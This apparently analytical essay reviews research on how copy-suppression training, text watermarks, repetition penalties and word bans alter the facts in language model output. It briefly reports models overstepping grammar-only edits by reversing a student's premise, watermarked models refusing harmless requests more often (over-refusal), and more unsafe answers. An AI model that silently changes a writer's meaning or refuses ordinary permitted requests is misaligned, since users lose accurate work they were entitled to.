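ParaPO's worst side effect was to make the model worse at quoting text when users ask for it. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama for the openings of public-domain books and for poems by title, its success rate fell from 26.5% to 1.5% after ParaPO training. Reciting a poem on request and accidentally copying text into a story both depend on the same memorised text, so training against one also suppresses the other.

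To separate them, Chen and colleagues added a switch to the system prompt, which included either "Copying: No" or "Copying: Yes" during training. The model learned to prefer the paraphrase under "No" and the memorised passage under "Yes". They also mixed in an equal amount of ordinary preference data to protect the model's other abilities. The table shows the results for Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions.

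| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web passages copied | 11-word overlap in creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Prompt against copying, no extra training | 16.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| ParaPO without a switch | 15.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| ParaPO, "Copying: No" | 7.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| ParaPO, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

The switch works, but neither setting makes the model both copy less and quote well. With copying allowed, the model recalls quotations about as well as before, but its creative writing overlaps with existing text just as much. With copying discouraged, it fails to recall most of the quotations it could before, and its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model answers open-ended requests, drops from 32.8 to 23.9. A product would have to detect when a user wants a quotation and allow copying for that request.

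The ordinary prompt against copying, which told the model to produce text "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet", reduced copying from web passages by a fifth but successful quotation by nearly two fifths. A company that adds such a sentence to its system prompt may therefore prevent a larger share of the quotations its users ask for than of the copying it wants to stop.

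### When models revise essays

The evidence on BloomScrub and ParaPO comes from small models that had memorised their sources. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models on essay revision. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised without AI after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

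To estimate changes in meaning, they compared each essay's sentence embedding before and after revision. The students' revisions moved the embeddings short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to edit minimally. GPT-5 mini caused the largest shifts and Claude Haiku the smallest.

Some of this measured shift in meaning is probably a change in style, because embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning, as Frias found. The models in the essay study replaced many words. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the difference between the word counts of the two drafts on a scale where zero means identical. Human revisions were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns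 by 31% to 56%.

The expert comments included advice on claims, evidence and reasoning, so they could also have led a model to change the content when it was told to correct only the grammar. But the comments can't explain the whole effect, because when Abdulhai and colleagues repeated the test without them, the models' revisions became more alike and changed the emotional language even more.

The individual edits are more convincing than the distances. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready. This reversed the premise, so the conclusion no longer follows. The model also deleted "perhaps" and added a condition about efficient introduction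 that the student hadn't written. No copying rule required these changes, and the student's sentence was already grammatical.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models often changed the writer's conclusion. Their examples prove that this can happen, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the problem, and embedding distances don't measure how many conclusions changed. It would be better evidence if readers counted the reversed claims without knowing which revisions came from a model.

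The researchers also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on a model were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without access to one. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, so the comparison doesn't show that the model made anyone neutral.

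The essay study is about editing, and paraphrasing involves much more rewording than correcting grammar does. If a model can reverse a premise while making small edits, instructing it to use its own words and preserve the meaning can't guarantee that the meaning will stay the same.

### Quotation limits and altered quotations

A limit on quotation length is a paraphrase requirement that applies only above a certain number of words or characters. The model may quote exactly up to the limit. For a longer passage, it has to shorten the quotation, report it indirectly or refuse. All three can be faithful, but rewording the text and keeping the quotation marks is not.

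BloomScrub's limit of 50 characters allows about eight or nine English words. If a protected article quoted the Gettysburg Address, an answer would reach the limit at "Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought". The rewriting prompt tells the model to use different words and makes no exception for quoted speech, though that instruction is wrong for anything inside quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how often the model turned direct speech into indirect speech and how often it attributed words to speakers that they hadn't said.

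Chen and colleagues' quotation test doesn't settle this either. It counted a quotation as recalled if its overlap score with the first 50 words of the original was above 0.5, so a poem with several wrong words can pass. A failure could be a refusal, a summary or an invented verse, which have very different consequences for a reader who wants to quote the poem.

When a chatbot misquotes a newspaper's articles, a copyright rule may not be the cause, even if the chatbot's system prompt limits quotations. Models also misquote without any such rule. The unchanged Tulu model failed the quotation test 72% of the time, even though the test was lenient and the works were in the public domain. The chatbot may also have retrieved a different version of the article, or read only a short extract and filled in the rest from memory.

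A paired test, giving the model the same article with and without the rule, would show how much the rule contributes. Chen and colleagues' results come close to such a test for recall from memory. The prompt against copying lowered successful quotation from 28.0% to 17.3%. Of the 83 failures per 100 requests with the prompt, about 11 can be attributed to it, and the other 72 would be expected without it.

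In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a reader could easily blame the wrong cause for an error. They gave the model the beginning of a news report about Gardasil, a vaccine then given in three doses over six months. With a prompt against copying, the model wrote "six months". With MemFree, it wrote "six weeks". BloomScrub's version mentioned three doses but no period. The MemFree filter may have blocked "months" and made the model choose "weeks". However, the model was continuing the report from memory, and the three versions also give different numbers of boys in the trials. Zhang and colleagues don't print the unconstrained answer, so readers can't tell whether the filter caused the error or the model would have written "six weeks" anyway.

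## Watermarks carried by word choice

A text watermark makes the model favour some tokens over others in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the right key. Because it acts on most of what the model writes, whatever the subject, even a small error rate would affect many more readers than errors in a copying filter, which acts only when an answer comes close to a listed text.

### The green list

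The best-known scheme is KGW, named after the initials of its first three inventors. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe it as a loop that runs at every token:

1. The software hashes the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
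3. The software adds a bonus δ to the logit (the raw score) of every green token.
4. It turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token.

If G is the total probability of the green tokens before the bonus, the new probability of a green token k is

p(k) × e^δ / (G × e^δ + 1 − G).

For a red token, the numerator is just p(k).

Suppose a document dates a meeting to May 12, and a model summarising it has written "The meeting is on May". For the next word, the model gives "12" a probability of 0.70, "21" 0.20 and other dates 0.10. By chance, "21" is green and everything else is red. A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies the weight of "21" by e^δ, or 7.39, which raises it to 1.48 and brings the total weight to 2.28. The wrong date then has a probability of 0.65 and the correct one 0.31.

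If "21" were red and everything else green, which is just as likely, the probability of "12" would rise to 0.85. But the average of 0.31 and 0.85 is 0.58, well below the original 0.70. With a γ of one half, and counting the other dates as a single token, the three options can be coloured in eight equally likely ways, and the probability of "12" averages 0.62 across them. KGW therefore makes this date less reliable even on average.

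The paper's first version of the watermark banned red tokens outright, which is masking with a new random blocklist at every step. Kirchenbauer and colleagues rejected it because "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", and the red list might forbid "Obama". They argue that the bonus largely avoids this problem, because a nearly certain word keeps the highest score even when it is red. Greedy decoding therefore always picks that word, but random sampling can still miss it. If a red token has a probability of 0.99 and all its rivals are green, the bonus raises the chance of picking a different token from 1% to 7%.

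The detector doesn't need the language model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. For a text of T tokens with g green ones, it calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With a γ of one half, a 200-token text by a person should contain about 100 green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the detection threshold at a z of 4, or about 128 green tokens, which about 3 in 100,000 ordinary texts should exceed. With a bonus of 2, their watermarked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The texts it missed were mostly predictable passages, including some the model had memorized, because the bonus rarely changes the next word when only one is likely.

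### Gumbel-Max and SynthID

Gumbel-Max leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces the random draw. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, explain that the software hashes the preceding tokens together with a secret key to give every token x in the vocabulary a number r(x) between 0 and 1. It then writes the token with the highest value of

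log p(x) − log(−log r(x)).

If the numbers r(x) were truly random, this rule would pick each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Suppose the key gives "12" the number 0.30, "21" 0.90 and the other dates 0.50. The totals are −0.54, 0.64 and −1.94, so the model writes "21". Over many different keys, the model would write "12" 70% of the time and "21" 20% of the time.

The chosen tokens tend to have high numbers, so the detector adds up log(1/(1 − r)) over the text, where r is each token's number. Ordinary text averages 1 per token, and watermarked text averages more.

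SynthID, from Google DeepMind, chooses each token in a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear many times, and pairs them at random. A keyed function gives each token a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners meet in a second round with a new scoring function, and so on. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text, and this average should be unusually high if the text is watermarked.

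Suppose that in one round of choosing the meeting date, "21" scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Then "21" wins if at least one of the two candidates is "21", which has a probability of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. With the scores reversed, "21" wins only if both candidates are "21", which has a probability of 0.04. The average of 0.36 and 0.04 is 0.20, the original probability of "21". The same calculation for "12" gives 0.56 and 0.84, which average 0.70. Under KGW, the equivalent average for "12" was 0.58.

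This balance depends on having two candidates in each match. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with more candidates, which makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the probabilities.

### What "distribution-preserving" promises

Gumbel-Max and two-candidate SynthID are distribution-preserving, or distortion-free. The guarantee is an average over keys. If ξ is the key, x the prompt and y a complete answer, then

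average over ξ of P(y | x, ξ) = P(y | x),

where the right-hand side is the model's probability of that answer without a watermark.

With one particular key, the answer can be very different. Verma and colleagues note that Gumbel-Max gives identical outputs whenever the prompt and seed are the same. Somebody who got "21" and asked again would get "21" again. People sometimes repeat a question and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning sign, but with this watermark they would see no disagreement. SynthID has a milder form of the problem. Dathathri and colleagues report that the version they tested makes responses to the same prompt less varied.

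Dathathri and colleagues also distinguish several strengths of the guarantee. The weakest covers one token at a time. It can fail over a whole response because the software reuses the same random numbers whenever the same few tokens recur, and the text may fall into a loop. They extend the guarantee to a whole response by skipping the watermark when those tokens recur, and this is the setting they tested on real users.

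### A thousand pairs of answers

The most direct evidence of harm comes from *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, which tested six watermarks on three models. It asked the models 1,000 questions and gave them the evidence for each. The table shows the net factual accuracy decrease at 90% detectability.

| Watermark | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 12.9% | 14.4% | 13.7% |
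| SWEET (KGW that skips predictable tokens) | 15.0% | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| GumbelSoft (a more varied Gumbel-Max) | 8.3% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| DiPmark (a distribution-preserving reweighting) | 6.8% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Gumbel-Max | 3.7% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| SynthID-style | 2.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |

The ranking is almost the same on all three models. Numbers and dates were affected most under KGW, the only watermark with a published breakdown by type of fact. In one example, the evidence gave a patient's fasting glucose range as 145–162 mg/dL, the peak after a meal as 210 and the lowest value at night as 78. The unwatermarked model reported all three correctly. The watermarked one wrote "145–160", "200–210" and "around 73", which a reader without the patient's chart would have no reason to doubt.

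SWEET's result is surprising because the method is meant to be gentler. It doesn't mark a token when the model's entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, is below a threshold (0.695 here). *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* found that many factual tokens have a higher entropy than that. The meeting date is one of them, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and so an entropy of 0.80 nats. SWEET would therefore mark the date as if it were a free choice of wording. Because SWEET marks fewer tokens, it probably also needs a larger bonus on each one to be equally detectable.

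The size of the KGW loss is a poor guide to KGW in normal use, because this test used short factual answers, which are highly predictable and therefore hard to mark. The unwatermarked answers had a perplexity of 1.45, and KGW raised it to 12.98 at 90% detectability. One heavily damaged answer began "Fasting glucrose range" and gave its units as "milligrm/dltrange". A company would be unlikely to ship a watermark that did this. The European code of practice also exempts texts of up to 200 tokens, so a provider doesn't need to put a strong mark in a one-sentence answer about a glucose test.

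The paper reports both flows for three more watermarks, again at 90% detectability. TextSeal turned 7.7% of answers wrong and 3.8% right, MorphMark turned 16.4% wrong and 4.3% right, and Unbiased Watermark turned 7.1% wrong and 3.5% right. The paper's 95% confidence interval for Unbiased Watermark's net loss, 3.1% to 3.9%, looks far too narrow, because flows of that size in 1,000 independent pairs give about 1.6% to 5.6%. A loss of two or three points in this study is therefore less certain than it appears from the printed figures, though similar losses on three models make pure chance unlikely.

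### Measuring prefix drift

*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* traces the errors to two causes. The watermark can directly affect the choice of the factual token, as when the green list promotes "21". It can also cause prefix drift, in which a change to earlier words affects later ones. In the paper's illustration, a watermark changes "The meeting is on" to "The session is on". The meaning is the same, but the model now draws less on "May 12" in the document and becomes more likely to write "May 21".

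To separate the watermark's direct effect on factual tokens from its effect through earlier words, the researchers watermarked only the ordinary words. At 90% detectability on Llama, the KGW loss fell from 12.9% to 2.4%, so about four fifths of it came from the direct effect. The loss fell from 3.7% to 1.1% for Gumbel-Max and from 2.7% to 0.9% for the SynthID-style mark. The remaining loss must have come from the earlier words.

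The researchers then measured the model's attention to the evidence. At each step, a language model computes attention weights, which control how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers added up the weights on the tokens that carried the relevant fact, such as "May" and "12" in the document, and averaged them over all the model's layers. They left the factual tokens in the answer unmarked, so any change in attention had to come from the watermarked words before them. As the watermark in those words became easier to detect, attention to the evidence fell under all six watermarks.

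A second experiment tested whether the effect builds up. The researchers gave the model three questions about the same document and moved one of them from first place to second or third. With a watermark, the model paid less attention to the evidence when that question came later, while position mattered much less without a watermark.

Attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses, and a fall in attention could accompany errors without causing them. The paper provides some evidence that the fall is a cause, because artificially restoring the attention cut the remaining KGW loss from 2.4% to 0.9%. For KGW, then, the results fit well with the explanation that a strong watermark produces odd wording, and that a model attends less to its evidence after writing odd wording.

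### A loss that should not exist

The same account has difficulty explaining why accuracy fell by 3.7 points with Gumbel-Max and 2.7 with the SynthID-style mark, since both watermarks are distribution-preserving. Let F(y) be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy with a given key is the sum of P(y | x, ξ) × F(y) over all answers. Averaging P(y | x, ξ) over keys gives P(y | x), so average accuracy must equal the accuracy without a watermark, with as many answers turning wrong as turning right on average.

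Prefix drift can't supply the missing explanation. Even a watermark that preserves the distribution can send an individual answer away from the evidence, as the paper argues, but ordinary random sampling does so equally often. The argument about averages also applies to attention. If the watermarked openings have the same distribution as the unwatermarked ones, attention to the evidence can't be lower on average, but the study found that it was. Either the watermark must have failed to preserve the distribution in the experiment, or something else must have changed the comparison.

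The appendix lists the same sampling settings for both runs, with sampling switched on at a temperature of 0.7, so the loss doesn't come from a baseline sampled differently. Chance changes to individual answers can't explain the loss either, because they cancel out on average in the net figure.

A fixed key is an unlikely cause of the lost accuracy. The guarantee holds only across many keys, and the paper doesn't state how the keys were chosen. But the random numbers also depend on the preceding tokens, which differ from question to question, so one key over 1,000 questions behaves much like many keys. Any remaining effect of the key should raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it, yet Gumbel-Max, DiPmark and the SynthID-style mark lost accuracy on every model at every level of detectability. Loops are also an unlikely cause, because the study banned repeated three-token sequences. A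 watermark that hashes the last four tokens, as SynthID's published version does, could therefore never hash the same context twice in one answer.

The most likely explanation is how the study strengthened the watermarks. KGW has a bonus that can be increased, but pure Gumbel-Max has no such setting. Its detectability depends on the length of the text and on how much choice the model has. Yet the study reports Gumbel-Max at 50%, 90% and 98% detectability, with losses on Llama of 0.6%, 3.7% and 5.5%. The paper doesn't explain how it moved between these levels. Verma and colleagues strengthened Gumbel-Max by raising the temperature. If *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* did the same and left the unwatermarked model at 0.7, at least part of the loss comes from the higher temperature and would appear without a watermark.

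The perplexity figures support the same conclusion. At a perplexity of 1.45, tokens average only 0.37 nats of surprise. By a rough calculation, Gumbel-Max would need 100 to 300 tokens of such text to reach 90% detectability, but the paper's sample answers are about 40 tokens long. Unless the typical answer was much longer, the study must have added randomness from somewhere. Putting more than two candidates in each match is a simpler way to strengthen the SynthID-style watermark, but that version no longer preserves the distribution.

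A better test would fix the temperature, draw a new key for each answer and run the unwatermarked model twice. If Gumbel-Max still lost three points, the implementation would have to contain an error, because mathematically the watermark cannot cause such a loss under those conditions. KGW's losses, by contrast, follow directly from its formula.

### Medical text

Hastuti and colleagues tested watermarks on medical language models, mainly Meditron 7B. The models had to continue medical passages, and answer and summarise health questions. Averaged over all tasks and watermarks, the scores given by a GPT-4o judge fell by 12.4% for relevance, 11.6% for coherence and 11.1% for factual accuracy.

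The paper concludes that watermarks often harm factuality more than coherence, but this depends on counting relevance as part of factuality. On average, accuracy fell slightly less than coherence did.

The paper separately counted disease names that were absent from a human-written reference text and didn't fit its meaning. Compared with unwatermarked output, their rate rose by 0.6 points under DiPmark, 1.8 under EXP-edit, 3.1 under KGW and 3.2 under SWEET. The paper also reports that watermarked texts introduced about four new disease names per 200 tokens, but this figure is hard to use without a matching count for the unwatermarked model, which would also mention diseases that the reference doesn't.

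EXP-edit did worst, although it is supposed to be distortion-free. In passage continuation, its scores fell by 34% to 37%, and perplexity on Meditron rose from 9.7 to 26.6. On another model's summaries, perplexity fell from 59.4 to 20.1. A distortion-free watermark should not change average perplexity, for the same reason that it should not change accuracy. Changes this large in both directions suggest that EXP-edit and the unwatermarked models ran with different sampling settings, so the 37% drop probably doesn't measure the watermark's effect.

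Hastuti and colleagues suspect that watermarks damage text by disturbing highly predictable tokens, such as the names of diseases. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* found many factual tokens at less predictable positions. Watermarks can disturb both kinds of token, so a watermark that protects only predictable tokens will leave many factual ones unprotected.

Watermarks can shift tone as well as facts. In *Signature vs. Substance*, Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025) compared four watermarks on OPT-1.3B, a small and old model. One watermark, SIR, raised the share of texts that a classifier rated as negative in tone from 47% to 68%, while another, KGW, raised the share of positive texts from 18% to 27%. They conclude that watermarks preserve meaning but change style. Their measures cover grammar, tone, length and the number of changed words, so they have much better evidence for the change in style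 than for the preservation of meaning.

### Refusals and safety

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. A watermark can interfere with this behavior because it favors some words over others regardless of their meaning. In a reply that should decline a dangerous request, for example, "dangerous" may be on the red list, which makes the model less likely to use it, and "ingredients" may be on the green list, which makes the model more likely to use it.

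Verma and colleagues tested KGW and Gumbel-Max on four models at a temperature of 1. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all four models scored lower with either watermark, and KGW lowered scores more. The effects on safety differed between models. Phi-3 Mini became more cautious, and its refusals of harmless requests, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, rose by 14.2% under KGW and 43.5% under Gumbel-Max. Qwen2 7B's refusals of harmless requests fell by 7.0% under KGW and 9.1% under Gumbel-Max, but its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%.

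A jump of 43.5% under a distribution-preserving watermark is a more extreme case of the same puzzle, and a fixed key could well be responsible. Whether a model refuses often depends on the first word of its reply. In a chat system, the tokens just before that word are the same for every user because they mark the start of the model's turn. If the watermark hashes only those tokens and the key never changes, the first word gets the same random numbers in every conversation. A key that favours "I" over "To" could then start a refusal ("I can't help with that") on thousands of unrelated questions. Another key could have the opposite effect, which would explain why the models moved in different directions.

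Verma and colleagues suggest that some models' refusal words may fall on the red list more often than others'. This explanation also requires a fixed key, since a fresh random list wouldn't favor any kind of word. An unlucky key is a weaker explanation for the loss of truthfulness, because if a key were equally likely to help or hurt each model, all four would get worse only one time in 16.

A company could remove a loss caused by one unlucky key by switching to another key, or by using a hash that includes part of the user's question, but neither change would remove a loss built into the method, as in KGW.

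### Twenty million Gemini responses

The strongest evidence that a watermark can be harmless comes from Google's own product, Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of users' queries to a model with the distribution-preserving version of SynthID and an equal number to the same model without it. They compared the feedback on about 20 million responses. The rate of thumbs-up differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant.

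Random assignment and real users make this a good test of whether people notice a difference, but it is a much weaker test of accuracy. Most people ask a chatbot about things they don't already know, and someone wrongly told that a meeting is on May 21 has no reason to press thumbs-down until they discover the mistake. Users rate few responses, so the number of ratings is far below 20 million. Many users presumably asked for advice, drafts or ideas, and responses of that kind contain few exact facts for a watermark to change.

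In a smaller experiment, raters judged correctness directly. They compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers by Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Their ratings showed no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness, relevance, grammar or overall quality. But the raters had no source document to check against, and the test could have missed a small loss of correctness. If raters judged one answer more correct than the other in 40% of the pairs, the test would have missed a true net loss of 2.7 percentage points about a third of the time.

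Scores on standard benchmarks didn't change either. These results, along with the proof that two-candidate tournaments preserve the distribution, make a large average loss in Gemini unlikely. They conflict less with *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* than they seem to, because that study tuned its SynthID-style mark to be detected 90% of the time in predictable, factual answers. Gemini's mark becomes weaker when the model has little choice of words.

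### Watermarks in use now

SynthID has marked text from the Gemini chatbot since at least October 2024, when Dathathri and colleagues published their paper. Other large providers held back from using watermarks. OpenAI had already built one for ChatGPT by then, but *SoK: Are Watermarks in LLMs Ready for Deployment?* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company decided not to use it, partly because of feedback that people might use the service less.

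The European Union's AI Act changed this in 2026. In August, Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude based on SynthID. It applies worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), and covers models launched in the EU after 2 August. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists many older models, from Claude Opus 3 onwards. For six of them, it warns that the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or related sampling settings.

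Anthropic maintains that the watermark has no practical effect on the content or quality of Claude's text. Simons (2026) reports the company's explanation in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*: the mark acts on "low-stakes" choices between words. The choice between "meeting" and "session" is low-stakes. But the watermark depends on token probabilities, so it can also act on the choice between May 12 and May 21 when the model gives both dates a substantial probability of being the one in a document. If Claude's version preserves the probability distribution, the better defence is that the watermark makes the wrong date no more likely on average.

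OpenAI followed in October with a plan to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU within weeks, according to Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. That detection rate is less demanding than the 90% at which *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* measured its main losses, and 200 tokens leave much more room for a mark than a one-line answer.

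Customers who build products on OpenAI's models can choose whether to turn on the watermark (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). They can therefore run a paired test on their own documents, with the watermark on and off.

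## Rules about vocabulary, length and format

Companies that aren't worried about copying or detection usually still have style rules. A bank may forbid its chatbot to name competitors, a magazine may ban phrases that readers associate with AI, and a support tool may have to answer in two friendly sentences or fill in a form for other software. Some of these seemingly cosmetic rules change the facts in a model's answer as readily as a copying filter does.

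### Banned words

Masking a word is simple only when the word is a single token. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, give the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" also removes every other word that begins with that token. Banning "atonic" only when it follows "cat" spares those words, but the model can then start a word it isn't allowed to finish, as probably happened with "necktube" in the experiment with forbidden vowels.

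Giving a model a list of acceptable substitutes doesn't prevent errors either. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had four small Qwen models classify film reviews. The prompt asked for the word "Positive" or "Negative", but in one condition the software blocked both words and allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Good" and "Enjoyable" or "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 points for the weakest model and by 8.8 to 9.2 points for the other three.

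Each review still had five correct answers available, so the models could still express the right one. Accuracy probably fell because the software compared the alternatives only by their probability as the next word. "Good" is a common word, and it may have ranked above "Disappointing" even when "Negative" was by far the model's most likely answer. Nguyen and colleagues call the result promising for content filters because most answers stayed correct. I am more cautious because a net loss of nine answers in a hundred is large for a choice between two options. Listing the alternatives in the prompt might have prevented some of that loss.

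### Penalties for repetition

Language models sometimes repeat the same text over and over, so decoding software offers several ways to discourage repetition. The best known is the repetition penalty. If a token has already appeared, the software divides its logit by a number θ when the logit is positive and multiplies it by θ when it is negative, which makes the token less likely if θ is above 1.

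Suppose a summary has to mention the painkiller Celebrex for a second time. The model gives "Celebrex" a logit of 10 and "Cerebyx", an epilepsy drug with a similar name, a logit of 8.5. If these are the only options and each is a single token, the model writes the correct name 82% of the time. A repetition penalty of θ = 1.2 divides the logit for "Celebrex" by 1.2, because the name has already appeared. The logit falls to 8.33 and the probability to 46%, so the model is more likely to name the wrong drug than the right one.

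The same setting can have a very different effect on another model. Adding 10 to both logits doesn't change the probabilities before the penalty, because they depend only on the gap between the logits. But dividing 20 by 1.2 lowers it by 3.33, twice as much as before, and the probability of "Celebrex" falls to 14%. A frequency penalty avoids this by subtracting a fixed amount for every earlier use, but the subtractions add up. At 0.5 per use, the correct name loses its lead of 1.5 after three mentions, and a long summary of a drug trial may need to use the name thirty times.

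A stricter rule prevents the model from repeating any sequence of n tokens. It works like a copying filter whose blocklist is the answer itself. If n is three and each word is one token, an article can mention the New York Times only once. The next time the model writes "New York", the software blocks "Times", and the model may well name the New York Post instead. In Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running models, the rule also blocks sequences that appear in the prompt for most chat models. A model summarising a report about the New York Times could then never write the newspaper's full name.

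Paech and colleagues describe two newer methods designed for fiction. DRY targets sequences that have already occurred word for word several times. XTC removes the most likely tokens when their probability exceeds a threshold. This makes stories less predictable, but XTC would be a poor choice for reporting facts. In the earlier example of a meeting on May 12, the model gave "12" a probability of 0.70 and "21" a probability of 0.20, so XTC with a threshold of 0.15 could delete the correct date and keep the wrong one.

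These penalties do the most damage when they discourage words that a factual text has to repeat. A contract has to use the same defined term throughout, and a medical summary has to keep the same drug name, while words like "however" and "important" can be varied.

### Removing phrases that sound like AI

Paech and colleagues wanted to remove the stock phrases that make a model's stories easy to recognise. They generated 2,000 stories with Gemma 3 12B and compared how often each word or phrase appeared in them with how often it appears in human writing. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common in the model's stories, and "unsettlingly" 3,833 times.

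They then suppressed lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 such patterns in several ways and had GPT-5 grade 1,000 pieces of writing from each condition. With the longest list, banning tokens outright lowered the quality score to 28 out of 100. The text became repetitive and incoherent, with spelling and grammar mistakes.

A gentler method, the Antislop sampler, waits until the model has written a complete banned phrase. It then returns to the first token of the phrase, multiplies that token's probability by

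10^(−10s),

and draws again. The strength s runs from 0 to 1, so a setting of 0.1 divides the probability by ten and a setting of 0.5 divides it by 100,000. The sampler removed every banned pattern and scored slightly higher than the unconstrained model. Backtracking also repaired most of the damage in the vowel experiment, so the two results support each other. The disadvantage is speed, which fell by 69% to 96% depending on the length of the list.

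Below full strength, the sampler allows a phrase if the model picks the same first token again. A hard ban on "Elara", which is also the name of a moon of Jupiter, would make it impossible to list Jupiter's moons correctly. If the model gives the name a probability of 0.99 and s is 0.1, the name still has a 91% chance after the reduction.

Paech and colleagues also trained the model to avoid the patterns, which does not slow it down afterwards. Their training method suppressed 83% to 92% of the patterns and kept the writing score within 1% of the original, and scores on mathematics and general knowledge within 1% to 3%. A more common method, direct preference optimisation, suppressed slightly fewer patterns and lowered the writing score by 6 to 15 points.

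The writing test doesn't show whether facts are preserved, because it used fiction prompts and graded formatting, coherence, repetition and general quality. Changing a character's name from Elara to Nadia doesn't harm a story, but a similar change might make a news report inaccurate.

### A game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using any of the related words listed on the card, and the others try to guess it. The game is a good test of word bans because the description still has to be informative. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 Italian cards and two open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters), Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Descriptions were limited to 30 words.

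They enforced the bans in four ways:

- The prompt listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root.
- The software blocked all tokens related to the forbidden words before the model started writing.
- The software let the model write, checked each finished word, and backtracked when it found a forbidden one.
- The software steered the model's internal activity away from the forbidden concepts, without mentioning the words in the prompt. It located the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into separate features. This test used only Gemma.

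Both models then acted as guessers. A description counted as guessable if the first token of the target word was among the guesser's ten likeliest next tokens. These are the results for Gemma's descriptions:

| Method | Followed the rules | Guessable by Gemma | Guessable by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
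| Checking and backtracking | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Internal steering | 55.7% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

Every ban made it harder to guess what Gemma was describing, and the request in the prompt had a larger effect than either hard ban. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model given an instruction becomes too cautious and leaves out useful information, while a blocked model has to find a precise paraphrase. With steering, the descriptions kept more of the information for the Gemma guesser, but nearly half of them broke the rules.

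The difference between 11.3% and 17.0% is 11 cards out of 194 and could be due to chance. However, the decoding bans beat the prompt in 10 of 12 comparisons across both guessers and all three describers, counting gpt-oss with and without reasoning separately. (With reasoning, the model works through the problem in a hidden draft before answering.) In both exceptions, gpt-oss without reasoning was the describer and gpt-oss was also the guesser.

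Some of the apparent advantage for gpt-oss is misleading, because descriptions that contain the answer are easy to guess. Its descriptions were about six points easier for Gemma to guess. Without reasoning, however, gpt-oss gave away the target word in 17.5% of its descriptions under either decoding ban, compared with 3.1% under the prompt. Leaks can't explain the result for Gemma's own descriptions, which gave away the target in 1.5% of cases both with the prompt and with tokens blocked in advance.

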